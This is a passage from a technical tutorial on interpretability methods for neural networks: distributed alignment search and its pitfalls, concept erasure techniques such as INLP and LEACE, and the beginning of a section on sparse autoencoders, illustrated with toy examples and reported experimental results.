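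One objection to splitting a direction into read and unread parts is that it can lead to rejecting a good direction. In the three-number network, the output depends only on c + 2d, so the only read direction is (1, 0, 2). The coordinate c splits into a read part, (0.2, 0, 0.4), and an unread part, (0.8, 0, −0.4). Swapping along the read part changes y by 0.4 instead of 2, so the correct direction loses 80 per cent of its effect.

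However, this result depends on leaving the read part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling makes the problem worse, but here it restores the full change of 2. It does the same for (0, 1, 1)/√2, because both directions then have the same read part, so the test accepts the wrong direction along with the right one. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has hundreds of read dimensions.

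A deeper objection concerns the choice of coordinates. The formula y = c + 2d can also be written as

y = (a + d) + (c − a + d)

On every input, a + d equals z and c − a + d equals zero. In this form, the supposedly illusory direction carries the answer, and c − a + d is the dormant part. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x as x − x + x, where either positive x could count as the one that matters. Makelov and colleagues accept this point for the toy network. In GPT-2, though, the equivalent rewriting would mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. They think explanations should keep components separate, because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

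Another possible interpretation is that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel. In the three-number network, swapping along (0, 1, 1)/√2 raises y by 2, and swapping along (0, −1, 1)/√2 lowers it by 2. Swapping along both is the same as swapping a and d entirely, which leaves y unchanged. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many MLPs would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since random weights produce the same effect.

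The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues interpret an IIA of 4 per cent as finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets about 92 per cent of the sentences right. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half while the probability of the right name drops only from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads together signal name position, so one component could contribute a lot without flipping many answers.

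Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. When they trained DAS on each head in layer 8 separately, every head had an IIA of about 0 per cent, even heads 6 and 10, which the earlier circuit analysis identified as sources of the position signal and whose removal lowered the combined score most. An IIA near zero therefore can't show that a component is irrelevant.

Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that makes the model give the source's answer for one pair may not work for any other, and it supports only the uninteresting causal model "return the source's answer".

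These objections reflect a disagreement about what an explanation should describe. Wu and colleagues take causal abstraction to describe how a network behaves under a chosen set of interventions, and two explanations that predict the same behaviour can both be correct. Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network does without intervention, and they treat its components as the natural parts of the answer. The choice between these views may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but a result that random weights would also produce is not reliable evidence of what the MLP in layer 8 learned.

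### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Both sides of this dispute assume that the search is limited to linear subspaces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider what happens without that limit. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map from hidden vectors to a new set of coordinates. The swap then works as in DAS, with this map in place of the rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can take any form, it can align any network with any algorithm for the same task, provided that:

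- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, so no layer loses information;
- at every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's variables in order;
- the network solves the task.

The map can work roughly like a lookup table. Each hidden vector identifies its input, so the map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm and store each in its own coordinate. A swap then produces a new combination of values, which the inverse map can send to any hidden vector that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn the chosen vector into an output.

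For the three-number network, one such map exchanges (−1, 1, 0) with (1, 0, 0), and (1, −1, 0) with (−1, 0, 0), and leaves every other hidden vector unchanged. Suppose the base is z = −1 and the researcher replaces only a. The new coordinates are (−1, 1, 0), which the reversed map turns into (1, 0, 0), so the output is +1. The opposite replacement gives −1. The coordinate a therefore has an IIA of 100 per cent, although the network never reads it.

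Sutter and colleagues learned such maps from data using reversible networks, whose input can be recovered exactly from their output. In their first task, comparing two pairs of objects, IIA with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With reversible networks, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. Even on an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80 per cent.

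They then tested sentences about two people on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. The proposed algorithm has one variable for the order of the names. With the reversible network, IIA was 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the task even when fully trained, so alignment can succeed in practice even where the theorem's last condition fails.

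The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The eight-layer reversible network scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, while the score for rotations roughly followed the model's progress. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them inclined to trust the linear maps, but they can't formally justify the preference.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the reversible network scored poorly on the test set. No map scored much above 50 per cent on the claim that an algorithm stores the first object's identity. The researchers think the reversible network was too small, since the information seemed to be present.

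### Restricting the map

Restricting the map is the obvious response, but it requires an assumption about how networks represent information. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear representation. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide whether a higher score justifies a more complex map. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and some of their remedies could apply here, such as measuring how well a map can learn meaningless labels.

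*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some empirical support for staying with linear maps. It notes that nobody had yet shown that a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need several dimensions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a representation, which allows only linear maps that don't lengthen any vector. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

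A linear restriction can't remove the problem completely, because (0, 1, 1)/√2 is already a linear solution. Looser linear maps make false solutions easier to find. With a rotation, a one-dimensional swap has to read from and write to the same direction. Other reversible linear maps can use a reading direction r and a different writing direction w:

h_new = h_b + (r·h_s − r·h_b)w, where r·w = 1

With r = (0, ½, 1) and w = (0, 0, 1), the swap in the three-number network reads ½a + d but changes only d. The hidden vector becomes (−1, −1, 1) and the output is +1.

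Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this also happens in language models. They call a feature parasitic if it combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Neither direction has to be unused or dormant. They give DAS only a little more freedom by rotating the hidden vector and then applying an unrestricted linear map to two coordinates.

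One test on Pythia-1B used an invented rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. English has no such rule, but a swap based on the subject's gender could still change the verb's number. Another test looked for the carried one in Llama-3.1 8B's two-digit addition. Ordinary DAS does poorly there, but the looser map worked much better, which might suggest that the model does have a carry variable.

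Two further experiments suggest that the model doesn't use a carry variable, or at least that the map hadn't found it. When the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, though they acknowledge that other components could have compensated. They also moved the hidden vectors to points throughout this subspace and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the subspace, but the model's answer changed along the other. By contrast, for subject-verb agreement, a feature the model does use, each group of inputs lay in the region that produced its own output. The carry information could also change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry variable shouldn't do.

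### Interventions outside the normal range

All of these swaps can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. Grant and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this divergence is common across many kinds of intervention. They reduced it in Boundless DAS by adding a term to the training loss.

An unnatural state can be harmless. Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it only affects parts that the network doesn't read, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. In the three-number network, swapping c gives (1, −1, 0), which no input produces because a and c always match. The mismatch is harmless because the network doesn't read a. Swapping along (0, 1, 1)/√2 moves d from 0 to 1, and the output changes only because of that unnatural value.

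A hidden vector can look natural and still be misleading. In a parasitic feature, the direction that changes the output may also vary on ordinary inputs. According to *Parasite Features*, a swap can then produce a hidden state that often occurs in the model, but not on the inputs being tested.

### Checks on a learned subspace

A researcher can repeat the whole search, including its training, on an untrained network with random weights. This is a harder test than comparing the result with a random rotation, because the search can fit its subspace to the random network too. If the score is about as high as on the trained network, it is not evidence of what the trained network learned. To test a claim about one component, she can randomise only that component, as Makelov and colleagues did.

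**New inputs and templates.** Testing on unseen names, facts and sentence templates detects maps that have memorised their training data. The reversible networks failed this test with new names. But the direction in GPT-2's MLP passed, because information can be just as general when the network doesn't use it.

The researcher can compare the whole direction with its read part, but she should also swap the entire component that contains the direction. In the three-number network, suppose a and d belong to one component and c to another. Swapping the whole a–d component does nothing, while swapping only (0, 1, 1)/√2 within it reverses the answer. This mismatch is the same warning sign as in GPT-2, but it could also mean that two real signals cancel, so it calls for further tests.

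A researcher can also remove the subspace and check performance, but she has to remove enough. Removing only (0, 1, 1)/√2 from the hidden vector (z, z, 0) leaves (z, z/2, −z/2), so the output is 0 and the direction looks necessary. If she removes both a and d, the output is still z.

**Distance from natural activations.** She can measure how far each altered hidden vector is from the nearest one that a real input produces. The table compares this distance with the share of the effect that remains when she swaps only the read part, without rescaling it:

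| Direction | Effect of the read part | Distance after the full swap |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 20% | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 10% | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1)/√2 | 40% | 1.41 |

The direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 scores higher on both measures than the coordinate that carries the answer. Leaving out coordinate a, which is unread, corrects the distances, because c and d have natural values after the first two swaps but not after the third. This correction works only if c and d are treated as separate components, because their combined effect on the output, c + 2d, is +1 after each of the three swaps.

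## Concept erasure: removing information and seeing what breaks

Concept erasure requires only a label for each input, such as the part of speech of each word, whereas distributed alignment search requires a causal model of the task. The researcher fits a function that removes the labelled concept from the hidden vectors, runs the rest of the network on the edited vectors, and checks what the network now does worse. If removing part-of-speech information makes a language model much worse at predicting words, and removing the same amount of other information makes it hardly any worse, the researcher infers that the model was using parts of speech.

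"Concept erasure" also refers to methods that stop image generators from depicting a chosen person or style, but these are meant to control a model rather than to study it.

### What a removal can show

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) named this test in *Amnesic Probing*. The test needs a control, because almost any change to a hidden vector makes a network perform somewhat worse. As a control, they remove the same number of randomly chosen directions.

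In the three-number network, removing a direction u of length 1 multiplies the output by

1 − (u_c + u_a)(u_c + 2u_d)

which averages 2/3 over all possible directions. A random removal therefore costs the network a third of its output on average, and removing a concept has to cost more than that to count as evidence. In a hidden vector with thousands of coordinates, one random direction costs almost nothing, but several hundred can cost a great deal.

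The table shows three removals that target the bit z:

| Removed | Hidden vector | Output y | Can a probe still read z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (z, z, 0) | z | yes |
| c only | (0, z, 0) | 0 | yes, from a |
| a only | (z, 0, 0) | z | yes, from c |
| direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | no |

Deleting c destroys the behaviour, although a probe can still recover z perfectly from a. Deleting a leaves the behaviour unchanged, and a probe can still recover z perfectly from c. Only deleting both erases z, which shows that the network needed z at this layer but not whether it used c or a. Patching each coordinate separately shows which one it used, so erasure is better suited to testing whether a network uses a concept than to finding exactly where.

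### Removing one classifier at a time

To erase a concept from thousands of coordinates, a researcher has to learn which directions to remove. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, does this with a series of linear probes:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the concept.
2. Remove the direction w from every hidden vector, so that h becomes h − (w·h)w ÷ (w·w). The classifier now gives every input the same score.
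3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no linear classifier beats always guessing the commonest label.

"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier could initially tell the two groups apart perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3 per cent.

One round may not be enough. Suppose a network stores two unrelated bits, z and n, as the hidden vector (z + n, n). The first coordinate minus the second is z, so the first classifier uses the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves (z/2 + n, z/2 + n). A classifier that outputs "+1" only when the value is above 1 still predicts z correctly on 75 per cent of inputs. The second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0), which erases n along with z.

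*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proved that INLP can remove more directions than necessary when the predictor is a linear regression. INLP removes the direction that best predicts the concept, but it should remove the direction of the covariance between the hidden vector and the concept, which is (1, 0) in the example. Removing that direction leaves (0, n), so one step removes z and keeps n.

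They had no such formula for classifiers, so they set up a contest:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(zᵢ, θ·Phᵢ)

Here θ is a linear classifier, and P is a projection that removes k directions. Training alternates between adjusting θ to predict the concept and adjusting P to make the prediction fail. Projections are awkward to optimise over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so Ravfogel and colleagues let P be any weighted average of projections. They called the method R-LACE. Removing a single direction from the GloVe vectors was enough to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender.

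An even simpler method works for concepts with two values. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues averaged the vectors of each class and removed the direction between the two averages. This single projection made gender about as hard to predict linearly as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

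### Linear guardedness and zero covariance

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why one projection can be enough to stop linear predictors from recovering a concept. A representation linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same average hidden vector, or equivalently when the concept has zero covariance with every coordinate of the hidden vector.

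The proof is short for a yes-or-no concept. Let p be the share of inputs with the concept, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average hidden vectors for inputs with and without it.

Suppose first that the class means are equal, μ₁ = μ₀. Any linear predictor then has the same average score on both classes. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average score. So a predictor that always outputs that average score does at least as well as the linear predictor.

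Now suppose that μ₁ and μ₀ differ. The best constant predictor always gives the concept a probability of p. If its weights start at zero, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to those weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This gradient equals minus the covariance between the hidden vector and the concept, coded as 0 or 1. Since the covariance isn't zero, moving the weights a small step along it lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the constant guess.

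The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. Suppose a coordinate is 1 in three-quarters of cases and −3 in the rest when the concept is present, and −1 in three-quarters of cases and 3 in the rest when it is absent. Both averages are 0, so the coordinate guards the concept. But if both classes are equally common, the coordinate's sign still predicts the correct class 75 per cent of the time.

### The smallest change that removes a concept

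The theorem settles what an eraser has to remove, but leaves it free to do anything else. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the eraser that changes the hidden vectors least, measured by average squared distance, among all those that consist of a linear map plus a constant. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average hidden vector, W is a whitening matrix, and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which reverses the whitening. The calculation has four steps:

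1. Subtract the average μ.
2. Multiply by W, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction and the coordinates are uncorrelated. W is the pseudoinverse of Σ^{1/2}, the square root of the covariance matrix of h.
3. Use P to keep only the part along the directions that covary with the concept in these new coordinates.
4. Reverse the whitening and subtract the result from h.

For a concept with two values, LEACE predicts the concept with the best linear predictor and subtracts the prediction along the direction of the covariance between the representation and the concept. In the example with two bits, the best predictor is the first coordinate minus the second, which equals z, and the covariance direction is (1, 0). LEACE therefore subtracts (z, 0) and leaves (n, n).

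| Method | What remains of (z + n, n) | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (z/2 + n, z/2 + n) | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Removing the direction between the class averages | (0, n) | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 |

One round of INLP makes the smallest change but does not remove all of z. Of the three results that guard z, LEACE's is closest to the original.

In the three-number network, the hidden vector has mean zero and covariance (1, 1, 0) with z. LEACE subtracts (1, 1, 0)(c + a)/2, which leaves (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The last row of the first table shows this result.

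Belrose and colleagues also compared the methods on BERT's hidden vectors for short biographies. Only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance while changing the vectors slightly. R-LACE came close but took about 100 times as long.

### Which properties BERT uses

BERT learned to fill in masked words, but researchers can also have it predict a word left visible, which is close to copying. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted visible words correctly 94 per cent of the time.

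| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% | 12% | 7% | 74% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 90% | 56% | 12% | 93% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92% | 90% | 62% | 97% |
| Type of name | 133 | 94% | 93% | 83% | 96% |
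| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

The clearest positive result is for coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Removing the part-of-speech directions lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by 4. Removing phrase boundaries slightly improved word prediction, even though a probe could identify them well (always guessing the most common label would be right 59 per cent of the time). Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how easily a probe identifies a property and how much removing it affects word prediction, but six properties are too few to settle the question.

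They also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the evidence is weak. BERT's hidden vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves very little. The random control lowered accuracy by 82 points, and removing the specific directions lowered it by only 5 more. When the words were masked, the nominal number of removed directions rose to 820, more than the vector contains. The random control and the targeted removal then both scored 4.67 per cent, so the experiment can't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations in that setting.

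The last column of the table shows the results of a test of whether INLP removed more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues attached the missing label to each hidden vector and retrained the output layer. The intact model gained 3 to 4 points when treated similarly, so full recovery would mean an accuracy of about 97 or 98 per cent. Accuracy reached that level after INLP removed coarse parts of speech but fell far short after it removed grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had removed other information along with the relations.

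When words were masked, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. BERT began to predict words like "rotate" where "and" belonged. It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal. This pattern is better evidence than the drop in accuracy alone, because general damage would not obviously produce it.

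### Later layers can restore the concept

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers and trained probes on later ones. When they removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had rebuilt most of the information, perhaps from parts of the hidden vector that a linear eraser doesn't touch. An erasure at one layer can therefore look harmless because later layers restore what it removed.

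The choice of eraser also affects which layer seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left parts of speech predictable above chance, while LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE did little until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues trust the LEACE result more because the damage from removing 360 dimensions is hard to attribute to one concept. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment with visible words, which used INLP but subtracted the effect of the random control, the damage also peaked at layer 11.

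Concept scrubbing erases a concept at every layer to keep later layers from recovering it. It is a different method from causal scrubbing, despite the similar name. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE at the first layer, erase the concept there, run the next layer on the erased vectors, fit LEACE again, and so on through the last layer. They can't fit all the erasers on the intact model because each erasure changes the hidden vectors that later layers receive. INLP is too destructive for this procedure, since applying it at several layers makes the model produce gibberish.

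They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte. Lower is better.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
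| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

SAL, an older erasure method, also prevents linear classifiers from recovering the concept, but it doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. It did much more damage than LEACE in every model, so a researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

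LEACE may also overestimate how much models rely on part of speech. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a program that makes predictions using only how often each token occurs. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should easily beat that program. The repeated erasures may have pushed these models into states they handle badly, the same problem noise causes in activation patching.

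The random control can't rule this out, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. With 18 parts of speech, as in the BERT experiment, the control would remove at most 18 of the 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA 7B, and 18 random dimensions account for 0.4 per cent of the variance on average. The part-of-speech directions probably account for more. A control that moved the hidden vectors equally far would be stricter. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts, with checks that the model's behaviour changes in the expected way.

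### Correlated concepts

Erasing one concept can damage another that correlates with it. Suppose a label v agrees with z on 60 per cent of inputs, and the three-number network does not use v. The covariance between v and the hidden vector is (0.2, 0.2, 0), which points in the same direction as the covariance for z. LEACE depends only on that direction, so erasing v subtracts exactly what erasing z did. The output falls to 0, which makes v look essential.

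The random control would not reveal this mistake, because a random removal reduces the output by only a third. Giving the label back would reveal it, because v predicts z on just 60 per cent of inputs and so can't restore the behaviour. The second control is therefore important even with LEACE, although it requires retraining part of the network.

INLP also does avoidable damage. According to Belrose and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed in theory and in experiments that it harms useful information orthogonal to the concept. In the two-bit example, this damage is the loss of n, which LEACE avoids.

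SPLINCE, a 2025 method, lets the researcher choose a second variable to protect. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), it removes the representation's covariance with the concept and leaves its covariance with the protected variable unchanged. This is impossible if the two covariances are parallel, as they are for v and z. SPLINCE and LEACE also lead to identical predictions if an unregularised linear classifier is retrained after a binary concept is erased. They could still differ in a test of whether the network uses the concept, where the later layers stay fixed.

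### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

Non-linear classifiers can still recover information that is linearly guarded. After the 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, a small neural network could still identify a word's gender association with 85 per cent accuracy. He and colleagues found the same after applying LEACE to hidden vectors from four image models, using photographs of faces and 85 pairs of attributes. They measured the classifiers' success by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the attribute scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, and small neural networks between 0.86 and 0.90.

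Suppose the hidden vector is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the concept is present and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent, with all four equally likely. Both classes have an average of (0, 0), so the concept is already linearly guarded and LEACE would leave the vector unchanged. But multiplying the two coordinates still reveals the concept every time, because the product is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

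A language model has many non-linear layers after the point of erasure, so it could recover a linearly erased concept. A harmless erasure is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept. Damage is easier to interpret if it exceeds the damage in the controls. Belrose and colleagues defend linear erasers on the grounds that networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces, which makes linear erasure at every layer a reasonable approximation. Erasing the concept at every layer also gives later layers fewer chances to rebuild it in linear form.

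Erasing a concept at the last layer is not always safe, even though only a linear map follows. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that safety depends on how many labels the model can choose from. In the four-point example, a classifier with four labels can use the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), one for each label. Each score is linear, but choosing the highest is a nonlinear step, and the chosen label identifies the quadrant and therefore the concept.

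They prove that a classifier with two labels can't leak a guarded concept in this way, under a simplifying assumption about its probabilities. A related result uses accuracy to bound the leak. If the concept is present in half of the inputs and no linear classifier can predict it with accuracy more than ε above chance, the predictions of any linear two-label classifier differ by at most 4ε in total between inputs with the concept and inputs without it.

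To test how much could leak in practice, Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for biographies, then trained classifiers specifically to leak it. With four to eight labels, these classifiers recovered gender almost perfectly. Ordinary two-label classifiers, trained to distinguish pairs of professions, leaked little. The results show that a classifier can leak gender, not that most do. Still, the guarantee for two labels doesn't cover a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

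### Leakage within groups

A concept can also be hidden across a whole dataset but still be predictable within a group. *Null It Out* gives the example of a set of biographies from which gender can't be predicted overall, although a classifier restricted to nurses can still predict it. To address this, the paper proposes training each INLP classifier on a single randomly chosen profession.

LEACE has the same weakness. After Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from vectors representing biographies, the gap between how often a classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158.

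He and colleagues explain why this is hard to avoid. In their main example, the concept is whether a chest X-ray shows a chest tube, and the task is to diagnose a collapsed lung. A tube appears in 39 per cent of the images with a collapsed lung and only 1 per cent of the others. The overall covariance between the hidden vector and the concept splits into three terms:

Cov(h, tube) = (1 − t)C₀ + tC₁ + t(1 − t)(m₁ − m₀)(r₁ − r₀)

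Here t is the share of images with a collapsed lung. The subscript 0 marks images without a collapsed lung, and 1 marks images with one. In each group, C is the covariance between h and the tube, m is the average hidden vector, and r is the share of images with a tube. LEACE makes the total zero. If the hidden vector still separates the diagnoses on average, m₁ − m₀ isn't zero, so the last term isn't either. The terms with C₀ and C₁ then have to cancel it, so at least one diagnosis group still contains linear information about the tube. Both groups can be free of that information only if the hidden vector loses its linear signal for the diagnosis.

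The X-ray data, 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand, show both problems. After LEACE, a linear probe tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5. But among new patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest attack still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 before erasure. Erasure also lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for the diagnosis from 0.91 to 0.73.

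Their remedy, TC-LEACE, removes C₀ and C₁ and keeps the last term. It raised the linear score for the diagnosis to 0.87, while tube detection within diagnosis groups stayed at 0.77. So it repairs most of the damage to the task but doesn't make the concept harder for a neural network to detect. The evidence from the face photographs was weaker. TC-LEACE helped where the two attributes were strongly associated, but the planned test over all pairs was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

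He and colleagues are concerned with privacy, but their result also matters for testing whether a network uses a concept. Suppose a network uses gender only when the text is about a nurse. Erasing gender over a mixed dataset might leave that information in the nurse texts, so a researcher could see no damage even though the network uses gender there. She can check for this by training probes within each group or by erasing the concept separately for each group.

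### Non-linear erasers

*Shielded Representations* (2023) targets the non-linear information that linear erasers can leave behind by replacing INLP's linear classifiers with small neural networks. Each round trains a network to predict the concept, then moves every hidden vector along the network's gradient towards the point where the predicted probability is one half. Unlike INLP, this method doesn't remove a dimension in every round.

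Such a method protects against the classifiers used in its training, but another kind of classifier may still succeed. Earlier non-linear erasers used kernels, which are fixed ways of comparing vectors non-linearly. Belrose and colleagues report that an eraser fitted with one kernel often fails against another. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the hidden vector could contain the concept in encrypted form, and no eraser could feasibly find it.

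He and colleagues prove a limit that applies even to a perfect eraser. Suppose the concept is associated with a task, and the erased vector is independent of the concept but still contains information about the task. Then the vector must reveal something about the concept to anyone who knows the task label. The same can happen without an association. Let the task label and the concept be unrelated bits, and let the erased vector record only whether they are equal. Anyone who knows the task label can then recover the concept exactly from the vector, even though the vector alone reveals nothing about it.

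Perfectly erasing a concept at one token position doesn't guarantee that the network has lost it. A transformer may have the task label available at another position, and attention can combine information from the two positions. Erasers that can change the hidden vector more freely also need stricter controls, because it is harder to tell whether any damage came from removing the concept.

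## Sparse dictionaries: finding features without naming them first

Concept erasure requires a researcher to choose a concept in advance and label every input for it, whereas a sparse dictionary needs no labels. Training produces a large set of directions, called the dictionary's entries, and each hidden vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. The researcher interprets the entries afterwards, so she may find features that nobody had thought to look for.

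### Why the dictionary is larger than the hidden vector

In the earlier example of superposition, five features share two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle. No rotation can give each feature its own coordinate, because there are only two coordinates. A dictionary can hold all five directions, but then every hidden vector can be written as a weighted sum of entries in infinitely many ways. For example, if one feature is active at strength 1, the hidden vector equals that feature's entry, but it also equals 1.62 times the sum of the two neighbouring entries.

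These multipliers are the codes. The first description has a single code of 1, while the second has two codes that add up to 3.24. Minimizing either the number of codes or their total size therefore selects the right description.

The same preference can lead to the wrong description when several features are active. If two features that are not neighbours both have strength 1, their sum is 0.62 times the direction of the feature between them. The sparsest description is then a single entry for that feature, even though it isn't active. A dictionary can undo superposition only if features are rarely active together, which is also the condition under which superposition works for the network.

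### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the entries and the codes together. Its encoder computes the codes f from the hidden vector h, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden vector from the codes:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a code is never negative. Each column of W_dec is one entry. Training keeps every entry at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could shrink its codes simply by lengthening its entries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of SAEs, give the basic loss as

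L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Raising λ leaves fewer entries active, which makes each hidden vector easier to interpret but its reconstruction less accurate.

Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of active entries per token. One measure of accuracy is the share of the hidden vectors' variance that the reconstruction misses. Another is how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real hidden vector. Some papers rescale this second measure so that the intact model scores 1 and the model with the hidden vector set to zero scores 0. If the loss is 2.5 for the intact model, 2.8 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros, the score is (10 − 2.8) ÷ (10 − 2.5) = 0.96, which sounds better than a rise in loss of 0.3.

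A better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy doesn't guarantee better features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry per token. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, because it would have a separate entry for every hidden vector.

### The founding studies

Two studies brought the method to language models in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

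In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues reported that an automated procedure rated their entries as easier to interpret than the units found by comparable methods. They could also identify more precisely which features were responsible for a given behaviour. Training the dictionaries took orders of magnitude less computation than training the language models had. They described a distant goal called enumerative safety, which is to list all of a model's features and so guarantee that it won't behave dangerously, for instance by deceiving people. Both studies are evidence that many entries have a recognisable meaning, which is a much weaker claim than saying a dictionary is complete.

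### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

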